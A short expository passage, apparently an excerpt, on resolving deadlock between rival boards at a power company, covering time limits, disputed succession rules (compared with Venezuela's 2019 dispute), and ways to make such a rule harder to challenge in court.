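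If the boards deadlock, the arbitrator falls ill and the court is slow, the reserve could stay locked long after the company needs it. A time limit can end the deadlock, but the outcome it triggers affects how the boards behave. If the incumbent's orders took effect after 30 days, the incumbent would only have to stall for a month. Transferring control from both boards to an independent manager on day 30 would be better, because then neither board would gain from waiting.

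Claimants may dispute the rule of succession itself. Venezuela's written constitution did not settle who was president in 2019, because the National Assembly and the highest court read it differently. At the power company, A could argue that "independent scrutineer" excludes anyone B's supporters recommended, or that the meeting that adopted the rule was invalid. Claimants could raise the same objections to a further rule for settling such arguments.

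The company can make these arguments harder to win. It can define the rule's terms narrowly, have the shareholders approve the rule while there is no dispute, and leave a dated copy with the registrar. A board that had taken office under the rule and used it for two years would then have trouble persuading a judge that the rule was void.
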